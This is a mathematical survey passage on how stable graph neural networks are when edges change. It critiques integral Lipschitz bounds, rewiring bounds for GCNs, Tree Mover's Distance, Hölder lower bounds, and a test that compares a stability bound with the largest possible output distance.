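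### The factor of root n and the missing second-order terms

The factor is expensive. With $\delta = 8$, the bracket $1+\delta\sqrt n$ is about 417 for Cora's 2,708 papers. Part of this comes from the method of proof, as a different argument for absolute perturbations makes clear. Let $v_j$ and $\hat v_i$ be eigenvectors of $S$ and $\hat S$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and $\hat\lambda_i$. Then

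$$\hat v_i^\top(\hat S-S)v_j = (\hat\lambda_i-\lambda_j)\,\hat v_i^\top v_j, \qquad \hat v_i^\top\bigl(g(\hat S)-g(S)\bigr)v_j = \bigl(h(\hat\lambda_i)-h(\lambda_j)\bigr)\,\hat v_i^\top v_j.$$

Every number of the second kind is at most $C$ times the matching number of the first kind. Squaring and adding them gives

$$\|g(\hat S)-g(S)\|_F \le C\,\|\hat S-S\|_F,$$

with no $\delta$, no $\sqrt n$ and no neglected terms. For one edge deleted from Cora's adjacency matrix, the right-hand side is $1.41\,C$, while the spectral-norm theorem allows up to $417\,C$ plus a remainder. The price is that the Frobenius norm keeps growing as edits accumulate. After 500 deletions it is about 32.

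Gama and colleagues remove the factor by restricting the perturbation. If $E/\|E\|$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the identity or its negative, the bound becomes $2C\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2)$, which they describe as independent of the number of nodes. The restriction is severe, since for a diagonal $E$ of norm 0.01, every entry must lie between 0.0099 and 0.01, so every weight must grow by 1.98 to 2 per cent.

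The independence also holds only to first order. The proof estimates one of the dropped terms as $2C\varepsilon^2\sqrt n$, which exceeds the term it keeps when $\varepsilon$ is larger than $1/\sqrt n$. For a graph of 1,582 nodes, this threshold is about 0.025. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimate of the dropped term is about four times the stated bound. The true error may be much smaller than this estimate, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

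### A deleted edge is rarely a small perturbation

Terms of order $\varepsilon^2$ are negligible when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, but $\varepsilon$ usually cannot be tiny when edges are unweighted. In the absolute model, the adjacency matrices of two different unweighted graphs differ by at least 1 in some entry however their nodes are numbered, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.

The relative model does not solve the problem either. Suppose a node in a graph without isolated nodes loses all its edges, and $S$ is the ordinary Laplacian. The node's diagonal entry falls from its degree $d$ to zero, so twice the product of its row in $E$ and its column in $S$ must equal $-d$. The column has length at most $\sqrt2\,d$, which forces

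$$\|E\| \ge \frac{1}{2\sqrt2} \approx 0.35,$$

however large the graph is. Renumbering does not help, because every node of the original graph had at least one edge. For a paper with a single citation link, one deletion is enough.

At that size a first-order estimate can be meaningless. If $E = -0.35\,I$, every weight shrinks by 70 per cent, and the term $S^4$ in a filter shrinks to $0.3^4 \approx 0.008$ of its original size. The first-order estimate is $1 - 4 \times 0.7 = -1.8$ times the original. The theorem describes many small errors in edge weights well, such as those in a correlation network, but it gives little information about the effect of an attacker who removes three citations.

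### From one filter to a whole network

In a GNN with $F$ features per hidden layer, each new feature is the sum of $F$ filtered signals, followed by a nonlinearity whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. An error therefore enters a layer in two ways. The layer's own filters have changed, and the signals that reach it already contain errors from the layers before. Adding these up over $L$ layers, Gama and colleagues obtain

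$$\|\Phi(S,\cdot)-\Phi(\hat S,\cdot)\|_{\mathcal P} \le 2C\left(1+\delta\sqrt n\right) L\,F^{L-1}\,\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

for a network $\Phi$ with one input feature and one output feature. Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna (2019), in *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations*, give the version with a single feature per layer, where $F^{L-1}$ is 1 and the bound grows only in proportion to depth.

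The factor $L F^{L-1}$ grows steeply with depth in wider networks. With 64 features, it is 128 for two layers, 12,288 for three and about 84 million for five. Much of this growth arises because the theorem limits each filter's gain to 1 separately, so a sum of 64 filtered signals can be 64 times as large as any one of them. By the same calculation, the output could be up to $F^{L-1}$ times as large as the input. Relative to this largest possible output, the bound grows only in proportion to $L$.

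### Can a GNN be both stable and discriminative?

Gama and colleagues use the theorem to explain why GNNs often outperform linear graph filters. Suppose two signals are eigenvectors of $S$, with eigenvalues 9.5 and 10. A linear filter that passes one and blocks the other must have a steep frequency response between those eigenvalues. If all edge weights grow by 5 per cent, the eigenvalues become 9.975 and 10.5, so a narrow filter tuned to 10 now blocks the signal it was designed to pass and passes the other. Flattening the response makes the filter stable, but the filter then treats both signals alike. For uniform stretching of an unnormalised operator, this limitation of linear filters does not depend on a loose bound.

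The proposed way out is the nonlinearity. On two nodes joined by an edge, the signal $(1,-1)$ has Laplacian eigenvalue 2. The ReLU turns it into

$$(1,0) = \tfrac12(1,1)+\tfrac12(1,-1),$$

so half of the remaining energy now sits at eigenvalue 0, where a stable filter may be as steep as it likes. A GNN could thus recognise high-frequency signals by the traces they leave at low frequencies.

The argument shows that the ReLU moves energy. It does not show that the energy still carries the information needed to tell two signals apart, and sometimes it does not. Take four nodes in a square, numbered in order around it. The signals $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)$ have eigenvalues 4 and 2. After a ReLU they become

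$$(1,0,1,0) = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)+\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),$$
$$(1,1,0,0) = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)+\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1).$$

The two signals have the same component at eigenvalue 0. If the filters respond equally to eigenvalues 2 and 4, more layers do not help, because each signal remains the same mixture of a constant and its own pattern. A sum readout gives both signals the same result. Other graphs and signals can behave better, depending on the graph. Gama and colleagues argue this by illustration but do not prove a theorem that defines or guarantees a GNN's power to discriminate.

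The nonlinearity also does not improve stability in this theory. The proof relies only on the nonlinearity not enlarging differences between its inputs, so a linear network with the same filters gets the same bound. The argument does give a reason why a GNN might work well with flatter filters than a linear model could.

Gama and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not guarantee that a GNN's filters satisfy the integral Lipschitz condition, and they add a penalty on $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$ in their experiments. They still claim that GNNs are stable and discriminative even when the condition is not enforced, which goes beyond what the theorems prove. A very small $C$ does not by itself make a filter useful. As Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna note, too strong a penalty pushes all the filter coefficients to zero, and the resulting filter is perfectly stable but outputs zero for every input.

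### Film ratings with a perturbed graph

Gama and colleagues ran their experiments on MovieLens-100k, a collection of 100,000 ratings from 1 to 5 by 943 users. Each of 1,582 films is a node, linked to the ten films whose ratings correlate most strongly with its own. A user's ratings form a graph signal, and the task is to predict the user's rating of *Star Wars*, which 583 users had rated. The researchers compared three models with 64 features and filters of five coefficients each: a linear filter bank, a one-layer GNN with a ReLU, and the same GNN trained with the penalty. The table gives each model's root mean square error, averaged over five random splits of the data. On the original graph, the three errors were almost identical.

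| Model | Error on the original graph | Change in output when the graph comes from less data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear filters | 0.84 ± 0.15 | Slightly larger than for the plain GNN |
| GNN | 0.84 ± 0.16 | About ten times that of the penalised GNN |
| GNN with penalty | 0.83 ± 0.14 | Smallest |

For the last column, the researchers trained on a graph estimated from 90 per cent of the data and tested on graphs estimated from as little as 10 per cent. In another test, they stretched the edges by slightly different amounts at each node, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.001 and 1. At small $\varepsilon$, the prediction errors of all three models barely changed. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the penalised GNN's error changed least.

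The results support the claim that a smaller integral Lipschitz constant makes outputs more stable, and on this task the added stability did not reduce accuracy. They give less support to the claim about nonlinearity, because the linear model predicted as well as the GNN, so the task did not require whatever extra discriminative power the ReLU provides. The comparison also lacked a linear model with the penalty, which would have separated the effect of the ReLU from that of flatter filters.

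In both tests the proved bounds were well above the measured changes, as Gama and colleagues note. With 1,582 nodes and $\delta = 8$, the bracketed factor in the bound is alone about 319. Two unit-gain filters can differ by at most 2 on an input of unit size, so only a bound below 2 rules anything out.

### More freedom per edge, less stability

An ordinary graph filter has one coefficient for each power of $S$, shared by all nodes. For models outside this class, Gama and colleagues refer to EdgeNets, a framework by Isufi, Gama and Ribeiro that covers convolutional and non-convolutional GNNs. In the most general EdgeNet, every edge has its own trainable weight at every step, so a filter of order four on Cora has more than 20,000 parameters instead of five. Such a filter can represent far more functions, including ones that treat two nodes with identical surroundings differently.

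Ordinary filters can be stable because changes in different powers of $S$ can cancel, but the extra capacity undermines this cancellation. For example, the response $h(\lambda) = 0.2\lambda - 0.01\lambda^2$ has zero slope at $\lambda = 10$. If all edge weights grow by 10 per cent, the first term rises from 2 to 2.2 and the second from 1 to 1.21, so their difference falls only from 1 to 0.99. The changes cancel because $S$ and $S^2$ have the same eigenvectors, so both terms act at the same frequency. Matrices with a separate weight for each edge generally have different eigenvectors from $S$ and from one another. There is then no single curve $h$ to flatten, so limiting the total change requires limiting the change in each term separately.

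Free edge weights also make it harder to determine the model's output on a perturbed graph. A newly added edge has no trained weight, and renumbering the nodes changes the output unless the weights are reordered to match. Models can avoid both problems by computing each edge's weight from a shared rule instead of training a separate parameter for it, as a GAT does with its attention scores. Such a rule restores permutation equivariance, but not the common eigenvectors that the cancellation depends on.

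### Generative models that use a GNN many times

*Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (Schmidt and Mateos, 2026) applies the bound to models that generate new signals on a given graph, such as artificial recordings of brain activity. A flow model starts from a random signal and moves it step by step until it resembles the training data. At each time $t$ between 0 and 1, a GNN computes the velocity from the current signal. An error in the graph affects every velocity, and the resulting error in the signal affects all later velocities.

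Let $r_t$ be the distance between the signals that the model produces on the original and the perturbed graph from the same starting point. If $M$ is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity with respect to the signal, then

$$\frac{dr_t}{dt} \le M r_t + \Gamma B_{\max}\,\varepsilon, \qquad r_1 \le \frac{e^M-1}{M}\,\Gamma B_{\max}\,\varepsilon,$$

apart from terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. Here $\Gamma$ is the GNN's own stability constant from the 2019 theorem, and $B_{\max}$ is the largest size of the GNN's input along the path. Schmidt and Mateos define relative perturbations with an extra factor of one half, so their $\Gamma$ contains $C$ where the earlier theorem has $2C$. The same limit, averaged over starting points, applies to the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of generated signals. This is the root mean square distance between samples after the best possible pairing.

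The factor $(e^M-1)/M$ is 1.7 for $M=1$, about 29 for $M=5$ and about 2,200 for $M=10$. Computing the path in finite steps changes the factor little. With 100 steps of the simplest method, it is about 26 for $M=5$. If the flow draws nearby signals together, earlier errors shrink, and the final error is much smaller than this bound. A sharper form of the theorem accounts for this, but its constant is harder to compute.

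Since the bound depends exponentially on $M$, Schmidt and Mateos penalised an upper limit on $M$ during training. They tested the penalised model on an artificial graph with 20 nodes in two communities, and on scans of one person's brain with 360 regions and 1,190 points in time. For the brain data, they re-estimated the graph from as little as 1 per cent of the samples. In both tests, the penalised model's outputs changed less than the ordinary model's. On the artificial graph, the samples it generated also matched the data better. On the brain data, they matched about equally well when the graph estimate was reliable and better when it was poor. The bounds were again far from tight, and they were looser for the brain data, where the graph is larger and the trained models had a larger $M$.

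Some generative models add a fixed graph filter to the learned velocity, usually one that evens out differences between neighbours as heat diffusion does. Because it is fixed, training cannot make this filter more stable. In *Stabilizing Filters for Graph Signal Generation* (2026), Schmidt and Mateos designed replacements that smooth the signal to a required degree with the lowest possible integral Lipschitz constant. A conference version, *Stable Filters for Generative Modeling of Graph Signals* (2026), minimised a substitute for this constant, the largest value of $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$. Limiting the substitute to $C$ allows the response to change by up to $2.3\,C$ between eigenvalues 1 and 10, while limiting the integral Lipschitz constant itself to $C$ allows up to $1.6\,C$.

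The heat filter has the response $-\kappa\lambda$ on the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the normalised Laplacian, which lie between 0 and 2. One of the smoothness levels in the paper limits the roughness $y^\top L y$ of the final signal $y$ to 0.1 for any starting signal of unit size. To meet this limit, the heat filter must have $\kappa \approx 1.84$, which gives an integral Lipschitz constant of 3.7, whereas the best possible constant at this level is 0.75. The filters that achieve 0.75 have responses that fall steeply near $\lambda = 0$ and flatten out towards $\lambda = 2$. In the experiments, filters of order two and four made the generated signals less sensitive to graph errors than the heat filter did, on the artificial graph and the brain data, without making the samples worse. The gain was clearer for the filter alone than for the full model, because the stability of the learned GNN varied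 between training runs.

The best filter depends on the kind of error expected. Schmidt and Mateos note that the heat filter would be optimal under absolute perturbations, where the ordinary Lipschitz constant matters. In their artificial test, they drew $E$ as a random symmetric matrix, which generally also puts small weights between nodes that had no edge. The brain data are more realistic because the errors came from re-estimating the correlations with fewer samples.

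## Measuring the size of a graph change, and testing whether a bound says anything

Deleting any single edge changes the adjacency matrix by 1 in the spectral norm, whether the edge is a paper's only link or one of the 168 links of the best-connected paper in the Cora citation network. A bound that uses only this norm cannot show which edges matter, so researchers have looked for other ways to decide which graphs count as close. Some use the degrees of the nodes or the boundaries between communities, while others compare the neighbourhoods from which a GNN computes its embeddings.

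### Rewiring between well-connected nodes

*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020) uses the GCN's normalised operator, in which an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ has the entry $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, where $d_u$ is the number of links of $u$. Let $E$ be the change in this operator. Because $E$ is symmetric, its spectral norm is at most its largest row sum of absolute values. Each row belongs to one node, so the norm can be bounded by examining the nodes one at a time.

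Their main example is a rewiring that deletes the edges $u$–$v$ and $u'$–$v'$ and adds $u$–$u'$ and $v$–$v'$. Every node keeps its degree, so all other entries of the operator stay the same. If node $u$ takes part in $R_u$ rewirings, then $R_u$ entries in its row fall to zero and $R_u$ new ones appear. Let $m_u$ be the smallest degree among the neighbours that $u$ loses or gains. Then

$$\|E\| \le \max_u \frac{2R_u}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(m_u+1)}}.$$

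The right-hand side is 2/3 for one rewiring among four nodes with two links each, and 0.02 if the four nodes have 99 links each. It equals the norm of $E$ in both cases. Rewiring between high-degree nodes matters less because a GCN gives each of their neighbours a small weight.

This protection applies when a fixed number of edges change, but not when a fixed share of them do. If every node has $d$ edges and rewiring replaces half of them, the formula gives $d/(d+1)$, which is 0.91 for ten edges and 0.99 for a hundred. Nettack's budget grew with the target's degree, which similarly removed the advantage of well-connected nodes.

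For a GCN with $L$ layers, $F$ features per layer and input features scaled to unit length, the proof by Kenlay and colleagues gives

$$\|X^{(L)}-X_p^{(L)}\|_F \le \sqrt F\, L\,\|E\| \prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|,$$

where $X_p^{(L)}$ is the output on the rewired graph. Unlike the integral Lipschitz theorem, this bound has no factor of $\sqrt n$ and no neglected terms, so it also covers large changes. Kenlay and colleagues still expect it to be loose in practice.

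Adding or deleting a single edge is harder to analyse because it changes the degrees of two nodes, which rescales all their other links. Kenlay and colleagues point out that, for such edits, the norm of $E$ is at least as large as its biggest entry. If two nodes are linked only to each other, deleting their link changes an entry from 1/2 to 0, so the norm is at least 1/2.

### Edges between communities

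A degree count does not show whether an edge lies inside a community or connects two of them. Testa, Battiloro and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks through the Lens of Small Perturbation Analysis*, traced this difference through the eigenvectors of the Laplacian. To first order, adding an edge between nodes $s$ and $t$ raises the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by

$$\delta\lambda_i \approx \bigl(v_i(s)-v_i(t)\bigr)^2,$$

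where $v_i(s)$ is the value of the eigenvector $v_i$ at node $s$. Deleting the edge lowers the eigenvalue by the same amount. The shift is therefore large where the eigenvector changes sharply across the edge.

In a graph with two dense clusters of ten nodes each, one Laplacian eigenvector has values close to $1/\sqrt{20}$ in one cluster and $-1/\sqrt{20}$ in the other. Deleting an edge inside a cluster barely changes its eigenvalue, but deleting an edge between the clusters lowers it by about $4/20 = 0.2$. Deleting any edge lowers the sum of all the eigenvalues by 2, because that sum equals the sum of the degrees, but the edge's position determines which frequencies shift.

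For a single-layer network, Testa and colleagues bound the change in output by the sum of an eigenvalue term and an eigenvector term for each edge. The eigenvector term measures how strongly the edit mixes different eigenvectors and includes a factor of $N$, the number of nodes. A second version weights each edge by its probability of changing. In tests on 50 artificial two-cluster graphs with up to ten deleted edges, the bound was much tighter than the 2019 theorem of Gama and colleagues.

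The elementary Frobenius bound is tighter still. One edge changes the Laplacian by a matrix of Frobenius norm 2, so the output moves by at most $2C$ per edge, where $C$ is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the filter and the activation function. Without the factors $C$ and $N$, the two terms in the bound of Testa and colleagues have squares that add up to 4, so their sum is at least 2 even before multiplying by $N$. Splitting the bound into two terms helps explain which frequencies an edit affects, but it does not improve the numerical guarantee.

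Testa and colleagues also trained a classifier on graphs with three communities of ten nodes. The label depended on whether the number of edges between communities was above the median. Perturbing edges inside communities barely affected accuracy, whereas perturbing edges between them reduced it rapidly. However, changing the edges between communities can also change the correct label, so some of the apparent errors may be correct answers for the altered graph.

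### Tree Mover's Distance

For models that sum over neighbours, *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) compares graphs through their nodes' computation trees. A node's computation tree has the node at its root, its neighbours at the next level, their neighbours at the level after that, and so on, with repeats allowed. An $L$-layer GNN's embedding of the node depends only on the first $L+1$ levels of this tree.

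To compare two trees, one adds the distance between the features at their roots to the cheapest total cost of pairing the subtrees below:

$$\mathrm{TD}(T_a,T_b)=\|x_a-x_b\|+w\cdot\min_{\text{pairings}}\sum \mathrm{TD}(\text{subtree of }T_a,\ \text{subtree of }T_b).$$

The weight $w$ can depend on the level. If one root has fewer subtrees than the other, blank trees fill the gaps, each a single node whose features are all zero. The Tree Mover's Distance (TMD) between two graphs is the smallest total distance achievable by pairing all the trees of one graph with all the trees of the other.

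If a path of three nodes has edges 1–2 and 2–3, and every node has the single feature 1, deleting the edge 2–3 gives a distance of 2 when the trees have two levels and $w=1$. Before the deletion, the trees of nodes 1, 2 and 3 have one, two and one child. Afterwards they have one, one and none. Pairing the two-child tree with a one-child tree leaves one child unmatched, which adds 1 to the distance. Pairing a one-child tree with the childless node adds another 1, and the remaining trees match exactly.

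If a one-layer GIN adds each node's value to its neighbours' values, applies no further function and then sums over the nodes, the updated node values on the original path are 2, 3 and 2, which total 7. After the deletion they are 2, 2 and 1, which total 5. The output changes by 2, which equals the TMD.

Chuang and Jegelka prove that the TMD limits the change in general. If the learned function in layer $l$ has Lipschitz constant $K_l$ and the readout has constant $K_{L+1}$, then

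$$|h(G_a)-h(G_b)| \le \left(\prod_{l=1}^{L+1}K_l\right)\mathrm{TMD}^{L+1}(G_a,G_b),$$

where $\mathrm{TMD}^{L+1}$ uses trees with $L+1$ levels. The level weights come from Pascal's triangle. For two layers, the adding-up step gives $(I+A)^2 = I+2A+A^2$, so the root counts once, its neighbours twice and the nodes at the next level once. With these weights, the distance in the path example is 8. The output of the simple GIN falls from 17 to 9, so the bound is again exact.

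The proof relies on functions that map zero to zero, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. Without it, the inequality can fail. For example, if every node has feature 0.01, the TMD between a graph with one isolated node and a graph with two is 0.01. But if the layer adds 1 to every node value, the two graphs' sums differ by 1.01. The standard bias terms in a GIN can have this effect.

Two different graphs can have a TMD of zero. If all nodes have the same features, a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles have the same computation trees, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours. A GIN gives the same output for both, so a distance of zero is appropriate. The Weisfeiler–Leman (WL) test repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and those of its neighbours, and no message-passing GNN such as GIN can separate graphs that the test cannot. With enough levels,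 the TMD is positive for every pair of graphs that the test distinguishes, provided no node has all-zero features.

In the TMD, edges between high-degree nodes are the most important. With two GIN layers and every feature equal to 1, deleting the edge $u$–$v$ changes the distance by at most $4+2(d_u+d_v)$. This bound is 12 if both nodes have degree 2 and 400 if both have degree 99. Kenlay and colleagues found the opposite order for a GCN. The difference comes from the GCN's normalisation, which a GIN lacks.

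### How well the distance tracks the output

Chuang and Jegelka trained GINs of different depths on MUTAG and report a strong correlation between the TMD of random pairs of molecules and the difference in the networks' outputs. An earlier distance, Wasserstein Weisfeiler–Leman (WWL), barely correlated with the output differences. WWL compares averaged node features and loses part of the tree structure. Molecule size may explain some of the correlation for TMD, because both the TMD and a sum readout tend to grow with the number of nodes.

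A second test, on perturbed molecules, bears more directly on stability. The researchers altered nodes, edges and features at random and plotted the drift of a three-layer GIN against the TMD. Their upper bound lay above the drift and reasonably close to it. But they estimated the Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio found in a sample, so the bound is not proved, and random edits do not reveal the worst case.

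The TMD also correlated with drops in accuracy on new kinds of data. For models trained on cancer tests in one group of rodents and tested on the others, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for WWL. These drops occurred between different datasets rather than after small edits to one graph.

Computing the distance took Chuang and Jegelka 0.34 seconds per pair for molecules of about 30 nodes and 32 seconds per pair for protein graphs of about 284 nodes.

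Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*, extend the approach to predictions about single nodes and links. Their unrolling distance selects only the trees that the prediction uses, pads them to the same shape, and adds up the feature differences under the best matching that preserves the edges. They prove a Lipschitz property for a broad family of models with sum aggregation. In the path example, deleting the edge 2–3 leaves the one-layer tree of node 1 unchanged, so its distance is zero and its prediction cannot change. The distances for nodes 2 and 3 are both 1. These node-level distances are more useful for node classification than one number for the whole graph.

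### Keeping different graphs apart

A network that outputs zero for every graph satisfies all these upper bounds. A lower bound supplies the measure of discrimination that the theorem of Gama and colleagues lacked. A graph embedding $F$ is bi-Lipschitz for a distance $\rho$ if there are constants $0<c\le C$ such that

$$c\,\rho(G,H)\le\|F(G)-F(H)\|\le C\,\rho(G,H)$$

for all graphs $G$ and $H$ in the chosen class. The upper inequality prevents a small change from causing a large drift. The lower one prevents clearly different graphs from having almost the same embedding. As *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) explains, the ratio $C/c$ limits how far the embedding distorts the distance. The ratio does not depend on the scale of the outputs, so it allows comparisons between models that raw drift does not.

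Being able to separate two graphs in theory is a much weaker property. It requires only that their outputs differ, and a difference of $10^{-12}$ would satisfy it. Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, measured how small such differences can become. They allow exponents in the inequality:

$$c\,\rho^{\alpha}\le\|F(G)-F(H)\|\le C\,\rho^{\beta}.$$

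These are called Hölder conditions, and the bi-Lipschitz case has $\alpha=\beta=1$. If $\alpha$ is larger than 1, small differences between graphs can shrink much further in the embedding. Davidson and Dym average over random weights in the lower inequality, so their results describe a network before training.

Their simplest example has two neighbourhoods, one with feature values $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the other with $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. A model applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ to each value and adds the results. If the bias $b$ is above $2\varepsilon$, both sums are zero. If it is below $-2\varepsilon$, the ReLU changes nothing and both sums are $-2b$. The sums differ only when $-2\varepsilon < b < 2\varepsilon$.

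Let $\varepsilon=0.01$ and draw the bias $b$ uniformly from $[-1,1]$. The distance between the neighbourhoods is 0.02, but 98 per cent of the biases give identical sums. The root mean square difference between the sums is about 0.0012. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks by a factor of 100, this difference shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so $\alpha=3/2$. A smooth activation, such as the sigmoid, separates the neighbourhoods for almost every bias, but only by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$. For neighbourhoods with $n$ members, the exponent for a smooth activation is at least $n$ in the worst case.

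More layers make the problem worse. Davidson and Dym prove that with $K$ layers, $\alpha$ is at least $1+(K+1)/2$ for ReLU sums and at least $2^{K+1}$ for smooth activations. With three layers, these lower bounds are 3 and 16. Ignoring constant factors, a TMD of 0.1 can then shrink to 0.001 in the ReLU network and to $10^{-16}$ in the smooth one, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve reliably. The same models satisfy an ordinary upper Lipschitz bound, so they look stable by that criterion alone.

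Davidson and Dym built pairs of trees around this weakness and trained several models to tell them apart. GIN, GCN, GAT and the two sum-based models from the theory all scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while SortMPNN scored 100 per cent. SortMPNN projects the neighbours' vectors onto a line, sorts the resulting numbers and combines them with learned weights, instead of summing over neighbours. Davidson and Dym prove both an upper and a lower Lipschitz bound for it, the lower one on average over random weights. On MUTAG it reached 91.0 per cent accuracy, against 89.4 for GIN, but both figures varied by about six points, so the advantage on ordinary data is unclear. SortMPNN also needs to know the largest neighbourhood size in advance.

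Each layer of a network can satisfy a lower bound even if the whole network does not. An earlier version of Davidson and Dym's paper claimed otherwise, but they withdrew the claim after other researchers found an error in the proof. They now give two graphs that the WL test separates in two steps but that no two-layer ReLU network of width 1 can separate, whatever its weights. Whether sufficiently wide networks satisfy a lower Hölder bound remains open. *FSW-GNN* (2024) set out to build a network whose embeddings are bi-Lipschitz without averaging over random weights.

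A lower bound does not make a model harder to attack. If $c$ is positive, every edit of size $\rho$ moves the embedding by at least $c\rho$, even if the edit is irrelevant to the label. The final classifier then has to assign the same label to the embeddings before and after an irrelevant edit.

### Large graphs from the same random model

Two graphs can also count as close because the same random process produced them, even if they share few edges. Suppose each pair of 1,000 nodes has an edge with probability 1/2. Two independent draws differ in about 250,000 pairs, and the Frobenius norm of the difference is about 707. The spectral norm is only about 45, because the random differences largely cancel. The adjacency matrix has a spectral norm of about 500, so the relative difference in that norm is about 9 per cent. With 100,000 nodes, the relative difference falls to about 0.9 per cent.

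Keriven, Bietti and Vaiter studied GNNs in this setting in *Convergence and Stability of Graph Convolutional Networks on Large Random Graphs* (2020). Böker and colleagues (2023) related GNN outputs to distances between graphs of any size and between their limits. According to Davidson and Dym, those results cover only graphs without node features and do not rule out very large exponents. This kind of closeness is useful when a model is transferred from one large network to another. It is of little use for studying attacks, because an attacker's edits do not cancel out. It also depends on nodes having many links, which most papers in Cora lack.

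### Comparing a bound with the largest possible distance

A proved bound on the drift is useless if the outputs could never be that far apart. For fixed weights and features, the outputs over all permitted graphs form a bounded set. The largest distance between two members of the set is its diameter, and no perturbation can cause a larger drift. In Gany and colleagues' test, a stability bound is informative if it is smaller than an upper bound on the diameter that does not depend on the perturbation.

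For a GIN, both quantities follow from a short calculation. Let $\delta$ be the spectral norm of the change in the adjacency matrix, let $q$ be one plus the maximum degree, and let $\lambda$ be the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices in a layer. Assume for simplicity that $\lambda$ is the same in every layer and that there are no biases. A layer creates new error because the changed edges carry its input, and it amplifies the error $\Delta_l$ that it receives:

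$$\Delta_{l+1}\le\lambda\left(\delta\,\|H^{(l)}\|_F+q\,\Delta_l\right),\qquad \|H^{(l)}\|_F\le(\lambda q)^l\,\|X\|_F.$$

Following the new error from each layer to the output gives the same term every time, $\delta\lambda^Lq^{L-1}\|X\|_F$. There are $L$ such terms. The size of any output is at most $(\lambda q)^L\|X\|_F$, so two outputs can be at most twice that far apart. The ratio of the two limits is therefore

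$$\frac{\delta L\,\lambda^Lq^{L-1}\|X\|_F}{2(\lambda q)^L\|X\|_F}=\frac{\delta L}{2q},$$

which is below 1 exactly when $\delta<2q/L$. The weights and features cancel, so the test needs only the graph and the depth of the network.

Gany and colleagues calculated the ratio for several ways of deleting edges from Cora and from 20 test molecules in MUTAG. Besides random deletion and the PR-BCD attack, they tested deleting edges in the densely connected core of the graph and deleting edges that lie on many shortest paths.

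| Deleted edges | $\delta$, Cora | Ratio, 2 layers | Ratio, 8 layers | $\delta$, MUTAG | Ratio, 2 layers | Ratio, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% | 4.23 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 1.27 | 0.32 | 1.27 |
| PR-BCD, 10% | 3.77 | 0.022 | 0.089 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| Dense core, 10% | 9.20 | 0.054 | 0.218 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
| On many shortest paths, 10% | 7.50 | 0.044 | 0.178 | 1.66 | 0.41 | 1.66 |
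| On many shortest paths, 50% | 12.92 | 0.076 | 0.306 | 2.44 | 0.61 | 2.44 |

On Cora, where $q=169$, the bound passes the test easily, and for random deletions it would still pass with 79 layers. The molecules have a maximum degree of 3, so $q=4$, and with eight layers the bound fails the test for every kind of deletion.

Gany and colleagues stress that an informative bound need not be tight. Cora passes the test largely because its maximum degree makes the diameter limit very large. With two layers and $\lambda=1$, the stability bound allows a drift of about 1,430 times the size of the feature matrix, while the diameter limit is about 57,000 times that size. A small ratio of the bound to the limit therefore does not mean that the embeddings barely move.

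The result also depends on the diameter limit. If the last layer ends in a ReLU, all outputs are non-negative, and two such outputs of size at most $r$ are at most $\sqrt2\,r$ apart, not $2r$. Using this sharper limit raises every ratio by a factor of $\sqrt2$. With four layers on MUTAG, deleting 10 per cent of the edges from the dense core gives a ratio of 0.78 in the original test but 1.10 with the sharper limit.

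On Cora, PR-BCD produced the smallest $\delta$ in the table, although it was the only method that chose edges to harm predictions. Deleting the same number of edges at random gave a larger $\delta$. A distance that ignores the features and the weights cannot measure whether an edit pushes a node's score towards another class.

The same test works for other bounds, such as the GCN bound of Kenlay and colleagues, where the ratio for $L$ layers is $L\|E\|/2$. One rewiring among nodes with two links has $\|E\|=2/3$, so the bound is informative for two layers but not for three. If the nodes have 99 links, it is informative for up to 99 layers. The TMD bound has the advantage that, by the triangle inequality, the TMD between two graphs never exceeds the sum of their distances from an empty graph. In the path example with two layers, the TMD is 8 and that sum is 26.

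### Why the bound for attention never passes

For the GAT, Gany and colleagues proved a bound that is never informative, whatever the edit. Each row of the attention matrix holds the weights that one node gives to its neighbours and itself. Two rows of non-negative weights that sum to 1 can differ by at most $\sqrt2$ in length. The proof assumes this maximum for every node whose neighbourhood changes, even if the lost neighbour had almost no weight. It then multiplies the change by an upper limit on the spectral norm of the whole matrix of node vectors, which contains a factor of $\sqrt N$ for $N$ nodes. If $B$ is the largest possible length of a node's output vector and $\delta_F$ is the Frobenius norm of the change in the adjacency matrix, the last layer alone contributes

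$$\sqrt{2N}\,B\,\delta_F.$$

Flipping a single edge changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, so $\delta_F$ is at least $\sqrt2$ and the contribution is at least $2\sqrt N\,B$. This minimum already equals the limit on the diameter, and earlier layers can only add more.

The failure comes from the proof rather than the GAT, since a simpler argument gives an informative bound for a small edit. In a one-layer GAT, deleting one edge changes the outputs of only two nodes, and each output moves by at most $2B$. The total drift is therefore at most $2\sqrt2\,B$, which is $\sqrt{2/N}$ times the diameter limit, or 0.027 times for Cora. With more layers, the change reaches more nodes, but the bound remains informative as long as some nodes are unaffected.

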